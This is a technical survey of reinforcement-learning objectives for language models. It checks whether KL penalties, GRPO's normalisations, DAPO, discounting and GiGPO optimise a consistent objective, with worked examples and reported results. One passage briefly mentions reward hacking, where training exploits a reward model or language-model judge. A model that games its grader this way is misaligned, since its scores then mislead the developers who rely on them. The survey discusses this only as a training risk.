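| Full gradient | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.91 | 0.871 |
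| Exact local penalty | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.816 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.906 | 0.952 | 0.61 | 0.808 |

The k3 loss comes closer to 91% than the exact local penalty does, but for an unrelated reason. The reversed divergence heavily penalizes abandoning tokens that the reference often uses, so the model keeps failing 9% of the time after A and 5% after B. The choice of first token then depends on this difference in success rates rather than on the later penalty after A. The k3 loss scores lowest on the full objective because it also gets the second token wrong. All three results assume that the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation.

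### What happened in language models

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. They always sampled from the current model, and the baseline for each response was the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They tried β from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, the Llama runs were unstable at every β except 0.1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed fully or partly at every β.

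Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. For Qwen, its scores were an average of 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. In a further run at β = 0.1, using k3 in both the reward and the loss also performed better than using it in the loss alone.

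This comparison does not isolate the effect of omitting later penalties, because using k3 in the loss also reverses the direction of the KL divergence. The two penalties may also differ in strength at the same β. In the 90:10 example, the k3 loss pulls about twice as hard, and in these experiments a lower β generally gave better results. Some of the gap may therefore come from k3 constraining the model more.

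They also tested asynchronous training, in which older versions of the model generate the responses and none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient. On an arithmetic puzzle task, training was unstable without any penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. A biased penalty can therefore help stabilise training even when it doesn't optimise the objective that it appears in.

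Yao and colleagues test the missing term more directly. Their method, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the original reward and then subtracts β times the sum of log-ratios from the current token onwards, which adds about ten lines of code. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems with β = 0.01. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts on MATH500 and on two 30-problem competition sets, AIME24 and AIME25.

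| Model and method | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no penalty | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 |
| 4B, penalty in the loss | 91.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 4B, FRPO | 92.9 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| 30B, no penalty | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 |
| 30B, penalty in the loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 |
| 30B, FRPO | 96.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 |

For the largest model, FRPO was clearly better than the loss penalty, with higher scores on all six benchmarks. For the 4B model, the loss penalty did better on both AIME sets and had the higher average accuracy per attempt on all six benchmarks. Results for the 1.7B model were mixed. The derivation is sound regardless of these results, but they suggest that following the stated objective more closely doesn't reliably make a model better at math. The objective also includes staying close to the reference, which the benchmarks don't measure.

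Yao and colleagues also put the penalty in the reward and then applied GRPO's normalisation, and all three models collapsed. The k1 runs of Shah and colleagues were stable, but they did not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all five responses in a group are correct and their summed log-ratios are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With β = 0.01, the penalties differ by at most 0.04. Normalisation turns them into advantages from +1.41 to −1.41, and would do so for any positive β. It also changes the objective for the reward itself, which the next section examines.

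### Recipes without a penalty

Many recent recipes avoid these problems by dropping the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), and explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve results. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its loss penalty entirely. In their code-reasoning experiment, training without a penalty worked best. The previous section's proof applies unchanged to such recipes, which have no later divergence penalties to omit.

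The case for dropping the KL penalty is weaker when training can exploit the grader. Ackermann and colleagues see this risk with language-model judges as well as reward models. The usual argument for dropping the penalty is that models naturally move far from their starting point as they learn to reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that this argument often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. The paper found a penalty useful in long training runs, although the penalty can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates.

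### When the reference moves

*Scaling Up RL* addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and resetting the optimiser's state. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models in stages to reason in another language, resets the reference and applies the penalty late in training. Removing both the reset and the penalty substantially lowered performance, but this test doesn't show how much the reset alone contributed. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets led training to regions where small parameter changes matter less and the reward model is more accurate.

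Resetting the reference to the current policy changes the objective. If the first round reaches its optimum, the new reference is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β). Training against it with the same β multiplies by exp(R/β) again, giving π_ref · exp(2R/β), which is the optimum for the original reference with a penalty weight of β/2. After n such rounds, the effective weight is β/n, so the penalty relative to the original reference weakens with each round even though β is constant in the code.

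Each round's objective is consistent as long as a restart keeps that round's reference, but a restart with the new reference can have a different optimum. With β = 1 in the two-token task, the first round's optimum succeeds 73% of the time after B, and the second round's succeeds 88% of the time. Resets normally happen between batches, so only one objective applies to each response. The change matters when developers save an unfinished response before a reset and use it as a prompt afterwards.

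Resetting the reference can also make an earlier error permanent. Suppose the first round uses the exact local penalty with β = 0.1 and ends with B at 50% and near-certain success after either token. Once that model becomes the new reference, success after A requires almost no further divergence, so even the full gradient would leave B at about 50% in the next round. The optimal policy under the original reference still chooses B 91% of the time, but the new reference no longer contains the difference that made B preferable.

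## Checking the group-relative advantage

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It also averages the loss over each response's tokens, which divides each token's weight by the response's length. When rewards depend only on the response, subtracting the mean just shrinks the average update by the factor (G − 1)/G from the section on the decision process, where G is the group size. Dividing by the standard deviation and by the length, however, changes what the update optimises.

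### The objective behind the standard deviation

Suppose a checker marks every response right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), and let p be the model's chance of success on a given prompt. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is the average of

(R − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇log π(y).

Three steps turn this into the gradient of a known function:

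1. The p in the numerator drops out on average, like any baseline that doesn't depend on the response.
2. The average of R · ∇log π(y) is ∇p, the gradient of the success chance. The update is therefore ∇p/√(p(1 − p)).
3. The derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, the update is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p).

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this objective and similar ones for other algorithms. Plain policy gradients maximise p itself, and fine-tuning only on correct samples roughly maximises log p. The arcsine objective is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1, so compared with plain expected reward, a small gain in p counts twice as much at p = 0.5, 3.3 times as much at 0.1 and 10 times as much at 0.01.

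Real groups are too small to reach such weights. At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, so all their advantages are zero. Davis and Recht give a formula for finite groups, in which the weight approaches √(G − 1) near p = 0 or p = 1 instead of growing without limit. For groups of eight, the weight ranges only from 1.86 at p = 0.5 to 2.65 at the extremes.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact update for a single group. If k of the G responses are correct, GRPO's update is the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation. An even split in a group of eight gives a multiplier of 0.5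 with the division and 0.25 without it, while one success in eight gives 0.33 and 0.11. The division therefore reduces the weight of evenly split groups relative to lopsided ones.

### Why a rising function does no harm by itself

The earlier consistency proof needed an objective that is linear in the probabilities of outcomes, and 2 arcsin(√p) is not. Davis and Recht's argument extends the result to this objective for a single prompt. Because 2 arcsin(√p) increases with p, the same policies maximise both.

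The group-relative advantage therefore passes the restart test. The best plan from the prompt maximises the success chance V(h) at every prefix h it reaches. A run restarted at h would maximise 2 arcsin(√V(h)), which increases with V(h), so the same continuation is best and only the size of the updates differs.

The same argument applies to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k also rises with p, but it favours hard prompts much more strongly. With k = 8, a small gain in p counts 5.6 times as much as under expected reward at p = 0.05, but only 0.06 times as much at p = 0.5.

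The formula for pass@k assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose a question is ambiguous, and the checker accepts only answer A with probability 0.6 and only answer B with probability 0.4, using the same answer for every attempt. Always answering A gives the highest p, 0.6, but a model that answers A 60% of the time and B otherwise has a pass@2 of 0.76. The model can do this by picking an answer with its first token and then sticking to it. If the run is restarted after that token, mixing the answers again would give the highest pass@2, so this version of pass@k fails the restart test.

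With several prompts, an increasing function can change the trade-offs between them. Davis and Recht point out that it doesn't change the final optimum if the model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, though it may affect the path of training. A real model has limited capacity and training time, so the weight each prompt receives matters. Bay and Yearick estimated these weights from the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the objective's gradient that falls on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts with one parameter each, GRPO improved the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. If developers save a prefix and use it as a new prompt, its weight will depend on its own success rate rather than on that of the original prompt,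 which can change the trade-offs when the model can't solve every prompt.

### Why the defence fails with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the model must trade success against divergence from the reference policy. The slope of 2 arcsin(√p) determines how much divergence a given gain in p is worth, so it is no longer enough that the function increases with p. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) observe in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that dividing the reward by the standard deviation σ is like replacing the penalty weight β with β · σ. The effective penalty is therefore weaker on prompts where the results are mostly successes or mostly failures.

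Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives where training settles in the large-group case. Let w = 1/√(p(1 − p)) be the weight on the reward. If w were constant, the KL-regularised optimum from the previous section would multiply the odds of success by exp(w/β). Since w itself depends on p, the optimum has to satisfy

p/(1 − p) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp(w/β),

where p_ref is the reference policy's success chance. Mroueh applies this equation to whole prompts. Applying it to a prefix as well shows whether the objective is time-consistent.

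Suppose β = 2, the reference succeeds on a prompt half the time, and it succeeds only 1% of the time from one rarely reached prefix.

1. At the prompt, start from p = 0.5, where w = 2. The odds become exp(1) = 2.72, so p = 0.731. Recomputing w and repeating gives 0.755, then 0.762, and the sequence settles at 0.765. There w is 2.36 and the odds multiplier is exp(1.18) = 3.25.
2. Conditioning this optimum on the prefix keeps the multiplier. The reference's odds there are 0.01/0.99, so the planned odds are 0.0328, a success chance of about 0.032.
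3. A run restarted at the prefix has to solve the equation again with p_ref = 0.01. The solution is about 0.068, where w is 3.96 and the multiplier is 7.26.

The restarted run would allow more divergence than the original plan and succeed more than twice as often. Mroueh notes that the equation can have several solutions and that p = 1 is almost always one of them. In this example, the solutions near 1 score lower on the penalised objective than the solutions given above.

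The table adds expected reward without the division, and repeats the calculation with Davis and Recht's weights for groups of eight.

| Reward term, with β = 2 | Success from the prompt | Planned success from the prefix | Success after a restart there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.622 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Divided by σ, very large groups | 0.765 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| Divided by σ, groups of eight | 0.731 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

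Groups of eight remove most of the discrepancy because their weights vary so much less.

The penalty in this example is also far stronger than usual. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default β in TRL, a widely used training library, and show that for small enough β the large-group optimum succeeds with certainty. The plan and the restarted run then agree, since both keep the reference's successful responses in their original proportions. With groups of eight and β = 0.04, the odds multiplier is at least exp(46), or about 10^20, so even a prefix with a one-in-a-billion chance of success under the reference would almost certainly succeed at the optimum. The conflict matters for β around 1 or higher, but has almost no effect on the optimum at the usual settings.

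Training may stop long before it reaches that optimum. Mroueh trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, although the equation predicts near-certain success on any question the reference solves even once in a million attempts. The success rate quickly approached 1 on some questions and oscillated on others, as it also can in the repeated calculation. It barely changed on questions that the reference never solved. These results broadly support the theory, but they don't test its prediction about prefixes.

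These calculations use the exact KL divergence of whole responses. GRPO's loss penalty acts like this divergence with its arguments swapped. For that case, Vojnovic and Yun find that when a question has one right and one wrong answer, the chance of success with large groups is at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04 this bound is 0.998, however rarely the reference model gives the right answer.

The changing weight also helps explain why it is a mistake to put the KL penalty in the reward before normalisation. Yao and colleagues show that, in the gradient of the intended objective, w multiplies the reward term but not the penalty. Normalising their sum rescales both terms and changes the standard deviation, so it optimises a different objective.

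### Dividing by the response's length

Averaging over tokens gives each token of a response of length L the weight (R − b)/L, where b is the baseline. The gradients of the token log-probabilities add up to the gradient of log π(y). If b stays fixed during the update and the responses come from the current model, the update is therefore the gradient of

the average of (R − b)/L.

We can leave out the standard deviation here because it scales the advantages of all responses to a prompt by the same factor. The baseline now affects preferences because the subtracted term is b/L, which a model can reduce by writing a longer response.

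Suppose one approach succeeds 60% of the time and takes 1,000 tokens, and another succeeds 50% of the time and takes 100.

| Baseline | Long approach | Short approach | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05/1,000 = +0.00005 | −0.05/100 = −0.0005 | Long |
| 0.1 | 0.5/1,000 = +0.0005 | 0.4/100 = +0.004 | Short |

The preference switches at a baseline of about 0.49, so the group-relative advantage fails the restart test. Suppose the model chooses between the two approaches at an early prefix that it seldom reaches, and most of its other responses fail, so that the prompt's mean reward is 0.1. Training from the prompt then favours the short approach at this prefix. In a group restarted from the prefix, every response uses one of the two approaches, so the mean reward is between 0.5 and 0.6 and training favours the long approach. The preference can also reverse during ordinary training, as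 the prompt's mean reward rises past 0.49. This is an example of the moving target described in the first section.

If the model only ever used these two approaches, it would end up with the better one. Dividing by length can still permanently lower the success rate when length depends on the outcome. Suppose habit X succeeds 50% of the time, with 100 tokens for a success and 1,000 for a failure, while habit Y succeeds 60% of the time and always takes 100 tokens. A model that always uses Y has a baseline of 0.6. At that baseline, the average advantage after dividing by length is 0 for Y and 0.5 · 0.4/100 − 0.5 · 0.6/1,000 = +0.0017 for X, so training moves the model towards X. Once the model always uses X, the baseline is 0.5, and X still has the higher average, 0.00225 compared with 0.001 for Y. The model ends up with the less successful habit because dividing by length shrinks the penalty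 for X's long failures.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* had identified in general terms that GRPO has this bias, favouring short correct responses and long incorrect ones. The paper also found the division by length in several open-source versions of PPO. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that explaining the bias by this division considers only the denominator, although a longer response also adds more terms to the sum. The objection doesn't affect the derivation above, because log π(y) already includes those terms. Their own analysis leads to a similar conclusion. A negative advantage lowers the probability of stopping where the response stopped, and of two equally rewarded correct responses, the shorter one is generally reinforced more strongly.

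They also used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. An objective based on reward alone wouldn't depend on length, but the loss fell as the responses grew longer. They attribute this to the division by length together with PPO's method of estimating advantages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

The size of the effect depends on how much answer lengths vary within a group. For the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Fatemi and colleagues report that correct answers on the MATH500 benchmark averaged 3,518 tokens and incorrect ones 11,519. At these lengths, the weight of a token in a correct answer relative to one in an incorrect answer is over three times what their advantages alone would give. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO training was unstable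 for a base model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, but stable for a distilled model with more uniform lengths.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is often mild. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect responses roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends after removing the length bias. However, Samineni and colleagues found longer outputs when they included incorrect responses in training. None of these experiments tests whether the preferred continuation changes after a restart.

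### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. As long as clipping has no effect, its update equals the unbiased update from the section on the decision process, up to a constant factor. Dr. GRPO therefore follows a time-consistent objective, with or without a correctly differentiated KL penalty.

*DAPO* (2025) introduced a recipe of the same name that still divides by the standard deviation, but divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of each response's length. All tokens in a group then have equal weight before the advantage is applied. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) says this is meant to prevent a rise in entropy (the randomness of the model's outputs) that would destabilise training.

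Length still has a small effect because a response's own tokens count toward the total. Take the two approaches above in a group of eight whose other seven responses average 550 tokens. The total is 4,850 tokens with the long approach and 3,950 with the short one. With a baseline of 0.1, the values are 0.5/4,850 = 0.000103 and 0.4/3,950 = 0.000101, so the long approach, which succeeds more often, now has a slightly higher value. The preference still switches, but at a baseline of about 0.06 instead of 0.49. Larger groups reduce the effect further.

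DAPO also discards unanimous groups, in which every response is right or every response is wrong, and samples more prompts to replace them. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, prove that this filter changes only the scale of the objective, since unanimous groups contribute nothing to GRPO's reward update. The result wouldn't hold with a KL penalty in the loss, because the filter would also remove the penalty from those groups. *UloRL* (2025) notes that DAPO drops the KL penalty, which avoids both this problem and the conflict between KL and the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, DAPO's reward term is therefore close to consistent, and its remaining flaw is the total token count. The next section covers DAPO's special treatment of overlong responses along with length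 limits.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some developers want varied answers, so they reward a response for differing from the others in its group. Subtracting the group's mean reward is then no longer harmless, because each response affects the other rewards in its baseline. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences for rewards that treat all the other responses symmetrically in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

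A response's externality is its effect on the expected total reward of the other responses in its group. The gradient of the group's total reward weights a response's own reward and its externality equally. Without a group baseline, the average update includes only the response's own reward. GRPO subtracts the other responses' mean reward, so its update also includes the externality, with weight −1/(K − 1), where K is the group size. The update therefore favors responses that lower the others' rewards, as in a tournament. For ordinary rewards, the externality is constant, so the usual argument for subtracting the mean holds.

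A bonus for differing from another response benefits both responses equally, so it should have a weight of 2 in the update, 1 for each response. GRPO instead gives it a weight of (K − 2)/(K − 1), which as a fraction of the intended weight is zero for K = 2, a third for K = 4 and three sevenths for K = 8. When K = 2, both responses receive the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it. Subtracting the mean also removes the reward when a developer gives every response the group's pass@k result, because all the rewards are then equal.

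Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each response with K times the change it makes to the group's mean reward. This gives an unbiased gradient of the group objective. They tested it on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions where the model should reproduce a given country's distribution of answers. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.20. GRPO with two samples per question increased the error to 0.49 by concentrating on the most common answer, while Team-GRPO reduced it to 0.08. With four or eight samples, GRPO's error was 0.18, only slightly lower than the untrained model's.

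On NoveltyBench, where the model gives ten answers to each open-ended prompt, GRPO with two samples reduced the average number of distinct answers from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. GRPO's first answers scored higher than Team-GRPO's, 9.04 against 8.51, as expected if GRPO had trained the model on quality alone. In twelve smaller runs where the theory gave an exact prediction, the trained policies matched it very closely, so the diagnosis is well supported.

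Correcting the gradient still doesn't make the objective time-consistent. A pairwise bonus depends on the squares of the response probabilities, so the group objective isn't linear in them and its value isn't a function of p alone. Suppose a response consists of A or B followed by C or D. Its quality is 1 if it ends in C and 0.8 if it ends in D, and it earns a bonus equal to the fraction of the other responses in its group that differ from it. Gao and colleagues' formula for the resulting policy gives these probabilities of writing C after A.

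| Update | Planned from the prompt | After a restart at A |
|---|---|---|
| Team-GRPO | 60% | 55% |
| No group baseline | 70% | 60% |
| GRPO, four samples | 80% | 65% |
| GRPO, two samples | 100% | 100% |

When a group is sampled from the prompt, responses that start with B already provide some variety, so the plan can favour C after A. A group restarted at A contains no such responses, so its variety has to come from the second token. Team-GRPO therefore fails the restart test here, even though it follows the stated objective exactly. GRPO with two samples passes only because the bonus cancels out, which leaves quality as the sole objective.

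## Checking discounts and length limits

Discounts and length limits both make a response's score depend on when it ends. The result of the restart test can therefore depend on whether the restarted run's token or turn count starts from the prompt or from the prefix.

### One constant discount factor

Suppose a response of n tokens earns γⁿ · R. The value at the prompt is then the sum of P(h) · γᵏ · V(h) over all prefixes h of length k, where V(h) discounts only for the tokens after h. Improving the continuation at h by g raises the value at the prompt by P(h) · γᵏ · g. The discount makes this gain smaller but keeps it positive, so the consistency proof still works. A run restarted at h may count tokens for the discount from the prompt or from h, since the two values differ only by the factor γᵏ, which is the same for every continuation.

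The objective stays time-consistent, but it now favours finishing sooner. A discount factor of 0.999 has the same effect as a one-in-a-thousand chance at every token that the episode ends with no reward. After 1,000 tokens, 37% of the reward is left. A 100-token answer that succeeds 40% of the time is worth 0.36, while a 1,100-token answer that always succeeds is worth 0.33.

If failures score 0, the discount gives no incentive to shorten or lengthen them. If they score −1, it favours long failures, because the penalty for a failure after 1,000 tokens shrinks to 0.37.

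### Blackwell optimality

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use Blackwell optimality, a concept from 1962, to study how strong a discount can be before it reduces accuracy. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. They prove that when a checker marks each response right or wrong, such a policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses on average.

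Let p be a policy's success rate, L the average length of its successful responses, H the maximum length and ε = 1 − γ. The discounted value is

p · (1 − ε(L − 1)) + remainder,

where the remainder is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε². When ε is small enough, any difference in p outweighs everything else. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L wins.

Their illustration has three policies. With numbers filled in, the first always succeeds, taking three steps 80% of the time and four steps otherwise. The second also always succeeds, but takes three steps half the time and four steps otherwise. The third takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time. The first is best for any discount factor above about 0.915, the third is best below that, and the second is never best.

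Long responses need a discount factor much closer to 1. A policy with a 90% success rate and responses of up to 4,096 tokens is guaranteed to beat every policy with an 89% success rate only if 1 − γ is below about 0.000003. This bound covers the worst case, in which the better policy always uses all its tokens and the other answers immediately.

The proof that a suitable discount factor exists requires a finite set of policies. A network can represent infinitely many, so Ayoub and colleagues consider the greedy version of each, which always picks the most probable token. There are finitely many greedy policies, and the paper derives an explicit bound on the discount factor for them. However, the bound approaches 1 extremely fast as the number of states grows, and the states here include every possible text up to the length limit, so the bound does not help in choosing a factor. The theorem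 also compares greedy policies only with one another, and does not show that training a policy that samples its tokens leads to the best greedy policy.

### Shorter answers at similar accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues searched for the strongest discount that kept accuracy on the training problems at least as high as without discounting. They trained four models with GRPO and decoded greedily. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt and the average response length in tokens.

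| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Length, no discount | Length, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
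| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |

Qwen2.5 14B showed a similar pattern on the last four tests. Its responses became 14% to 22% shorter, its AMC score rose from 50% to 59.5%, and its other scores changed by less than one percentage point. The equal accuracy is partly due to how the discount was selected, but that selection used training problems, while the table reports results on test problems. The discounted runs sometimes sampled more responses per prompt to make up for the responses being shorter, which may have contributed to the gains on AMC and AIME.

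In a separate series of runs with Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounts kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

### Discounting the reward but not the KL penalty

The final recipe discounts only the reward for correctness. It adds an undiscounted reward for correct formatting and subtracts an undiscounted KL penalty:

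average of (γᴷ · correctness + formatting) − β · KL,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. This objective passes the restart test if the restarted run inherits the count K, because the total reward is then a fixed function of the whole transcript, as the proof for the KL penalty requires.

If the discount's token count starts again from zero when a run is restarted partway through a response, the objective is not time-consistent. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a plan made at the prompt multiplies the reward by 0.37 for the first 1,000 tokens. A run restarted after those tokens doesn't apply this factor, so it gives the reward 2.7 times as much weight relative to the KL penalty.

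Suppose the model is about to answer after 1,000 reasoning tokens, and the reference policy would be right 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, the plan from the prompt multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(0.37/0.5), or about 2.1, which raises the success rate to 19%. The restarted run multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which raises it to 45%. At the more usual β = 0.04, both success rates exceed 99.9%. But after 10,000 tokens at the same discount, the plan from the prompt multiplies the reward by 0.00005, so it stays very close to the reference policy even with β = 0.04.

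This conflict can affect ordinary training, depending on where the code applies the discount. Ayoub and colleagues score the whole response, so they measure the discount at every token from the prompt. A PPO implementation may instead measure the reward's discount from the current token and put an undiscounted KL penalty in the loss. Each token's update then weighs reward against divergence as if the run had restarted at that token, so the balance differs between earlier and later tokens. Putting the penalty in the reward and discounting both by the same factor removes the conflict. Ayoub and colleagues report that verl, a popular training library, discounts the formatting reward as well as the correctness reward.

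### Adding discounted and undiscounted advantages

Methods for training agents over many turns often combine two advantages. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which computes GRPO's usual advantage from the undiscounted return of the whole episode. It also finds environment states that occur more than once in the group, such as the same page of search results, and computes a step advantage by comparing the discounted returns that followed each action taken there. The update adds the step advantage, multiplied by a weight ω, to the episode advantage.

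The discount is meant to reduce the credit that earlier mistakes get in a successful episode. Suppose an agent clicks on the wrong product, goes back to the results and then clicks on the right one. Without a discount, both clicks would get equal credit. With a factor of 0.8 per turn, the wrong click gets 0.64 and the right one gets 1.

But the sum of a constant and an exponential is not exponential. With ω = 1 and no division by the standard deviation, a success k turns away has weight 1 + 0.8ᵏ. The table compares a 75% chance of success in k turns with certain success in k + 4 turns.

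| k | 75% chance in k turns | Certain success in k + 4 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.41 |

Certain success ranks above the 75% chance when the choice is ten turns away, but below it when the model reaches the choice. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same kind of reversal. It affects training even if nobody restarts an episode, because the update at each turn counts time from that turn. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 75% chance at the moment of choice. Updates at earlier turns can at most teach it to avoid reaching that choice, as the sophisticated agent does in the gym example.

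A milder discount allows reversals over a narrower range of success probabilities. With a factor of 0.95, the preference changes between k = 10 and k = 0 only if the riskier option's chance of success is between 0.907 and 0.931. The discount also applies only to states that recur. A state that occurs once has no other outcome to compare with, so its step advantage is zero and only the undiscounted part remains.

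Three later papers, *State2State* (2026), *TAPO* (2026) and *SIRI* (2026), describe GiGPO's sum in the same way, and *State2State* also trains agents with it. Other methods that combine two levels of credit differ in whether they mix discounts:

- Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T2PO*, add GiGPO's step advantage to an episode advantage that they also discount by turn. If both use the same factor, success k turns away has a weight of 1 + ω times that factor to the power k, so the discount causes no reversal.
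- Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, discount by 0.95 per turn but not per token. They subtract each response's average token advantage before adding the rest to its turn advantage, so the undiscounted part doesn't change the response's average credit. It can still affect single tokens. If the tenth token of a 100-token response settles which option the agent takes, and the critic is accurate, the subtraction removes only a tenth of that token's undiscounted advantage.
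- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, start each turn's token-level calculation from the turn's advantage instead of adding the two. If the token discount is below 1, reasoning in the current turn reduces the reward but reasoning in later turns doesn't. At 0.999 per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning that raise the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 look worthwhile from an earlier turn. When that turn begins, they are worth only 0.33, less than the 0.5 for acting at once. A token discount of 1 removes this problem.

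(The third bullet's method also confines KL penalties to their own turn, so earlier turns ignore the divergence they cause later.)

Feng and colleagues use mixed discounts and still report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the discount, so they don't show whether a consistent version would do better.

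### The omitted outer factor

Even with a single constant discount γ, most algorithms don't use the exact policy gradient, because they leave out the factor γᵗ that multiplies the term for step t. Nota and Thomas (2020) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that for any γ below 1, there are tasks where the resulting update is not the gradient of any function.

Their example has two steps. At the first, the agent continues with probability p₁ and otherwise stops with no reward. At the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂. A separate parameter controls each probability, θ₁ for p₁ and θ₂ for p₂. The discounted objective is γp₁p₂. Writing p₁′ and p₂′ for the derivatives, the updates are:

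| Parameter | Exact gradient | Without the outer factor |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | γp₁′p₂ | γp₁′p₂ |
| θ₂ | γp₁p₂′ | p₁p₂′ |

If the right-hand column were the gradient of a smooth function, differentiating its first entry with respect to θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating its second entry with respect to θ₁. The two derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which are equal only when γ = 1.

The mismatch is harmless in this task, since both updates raise p₁ and p₂, but it can lead to a bad policy when several steps share a parameter, as they do in a language model. In another of their examples, one parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B at every step. At the first step, A earns +1 and B earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 and later leads to +100, while B earns +2 and later leads to −100. With γ = 0, the exact gradient depends only on the first reward and favours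 A. Without the outer factor, the second step's immediate reward also counts in full. B earns 4 more than A at that step, which outweighs the 2 more that A earns at the first, so training moves towards always choosing B. That is the worst policy by either standard, with a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for 0.99 or higher in long tasks. They reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO, and found that all of them omit the outer factor. Only one of the original papers acknowledges the omission. A revision in October 2026 clarified the result's scope. For example, PPO's loss for a fixed batch of responses does have a gradient, even if the expected updates don't follow a single objective as the sampling policy changes.

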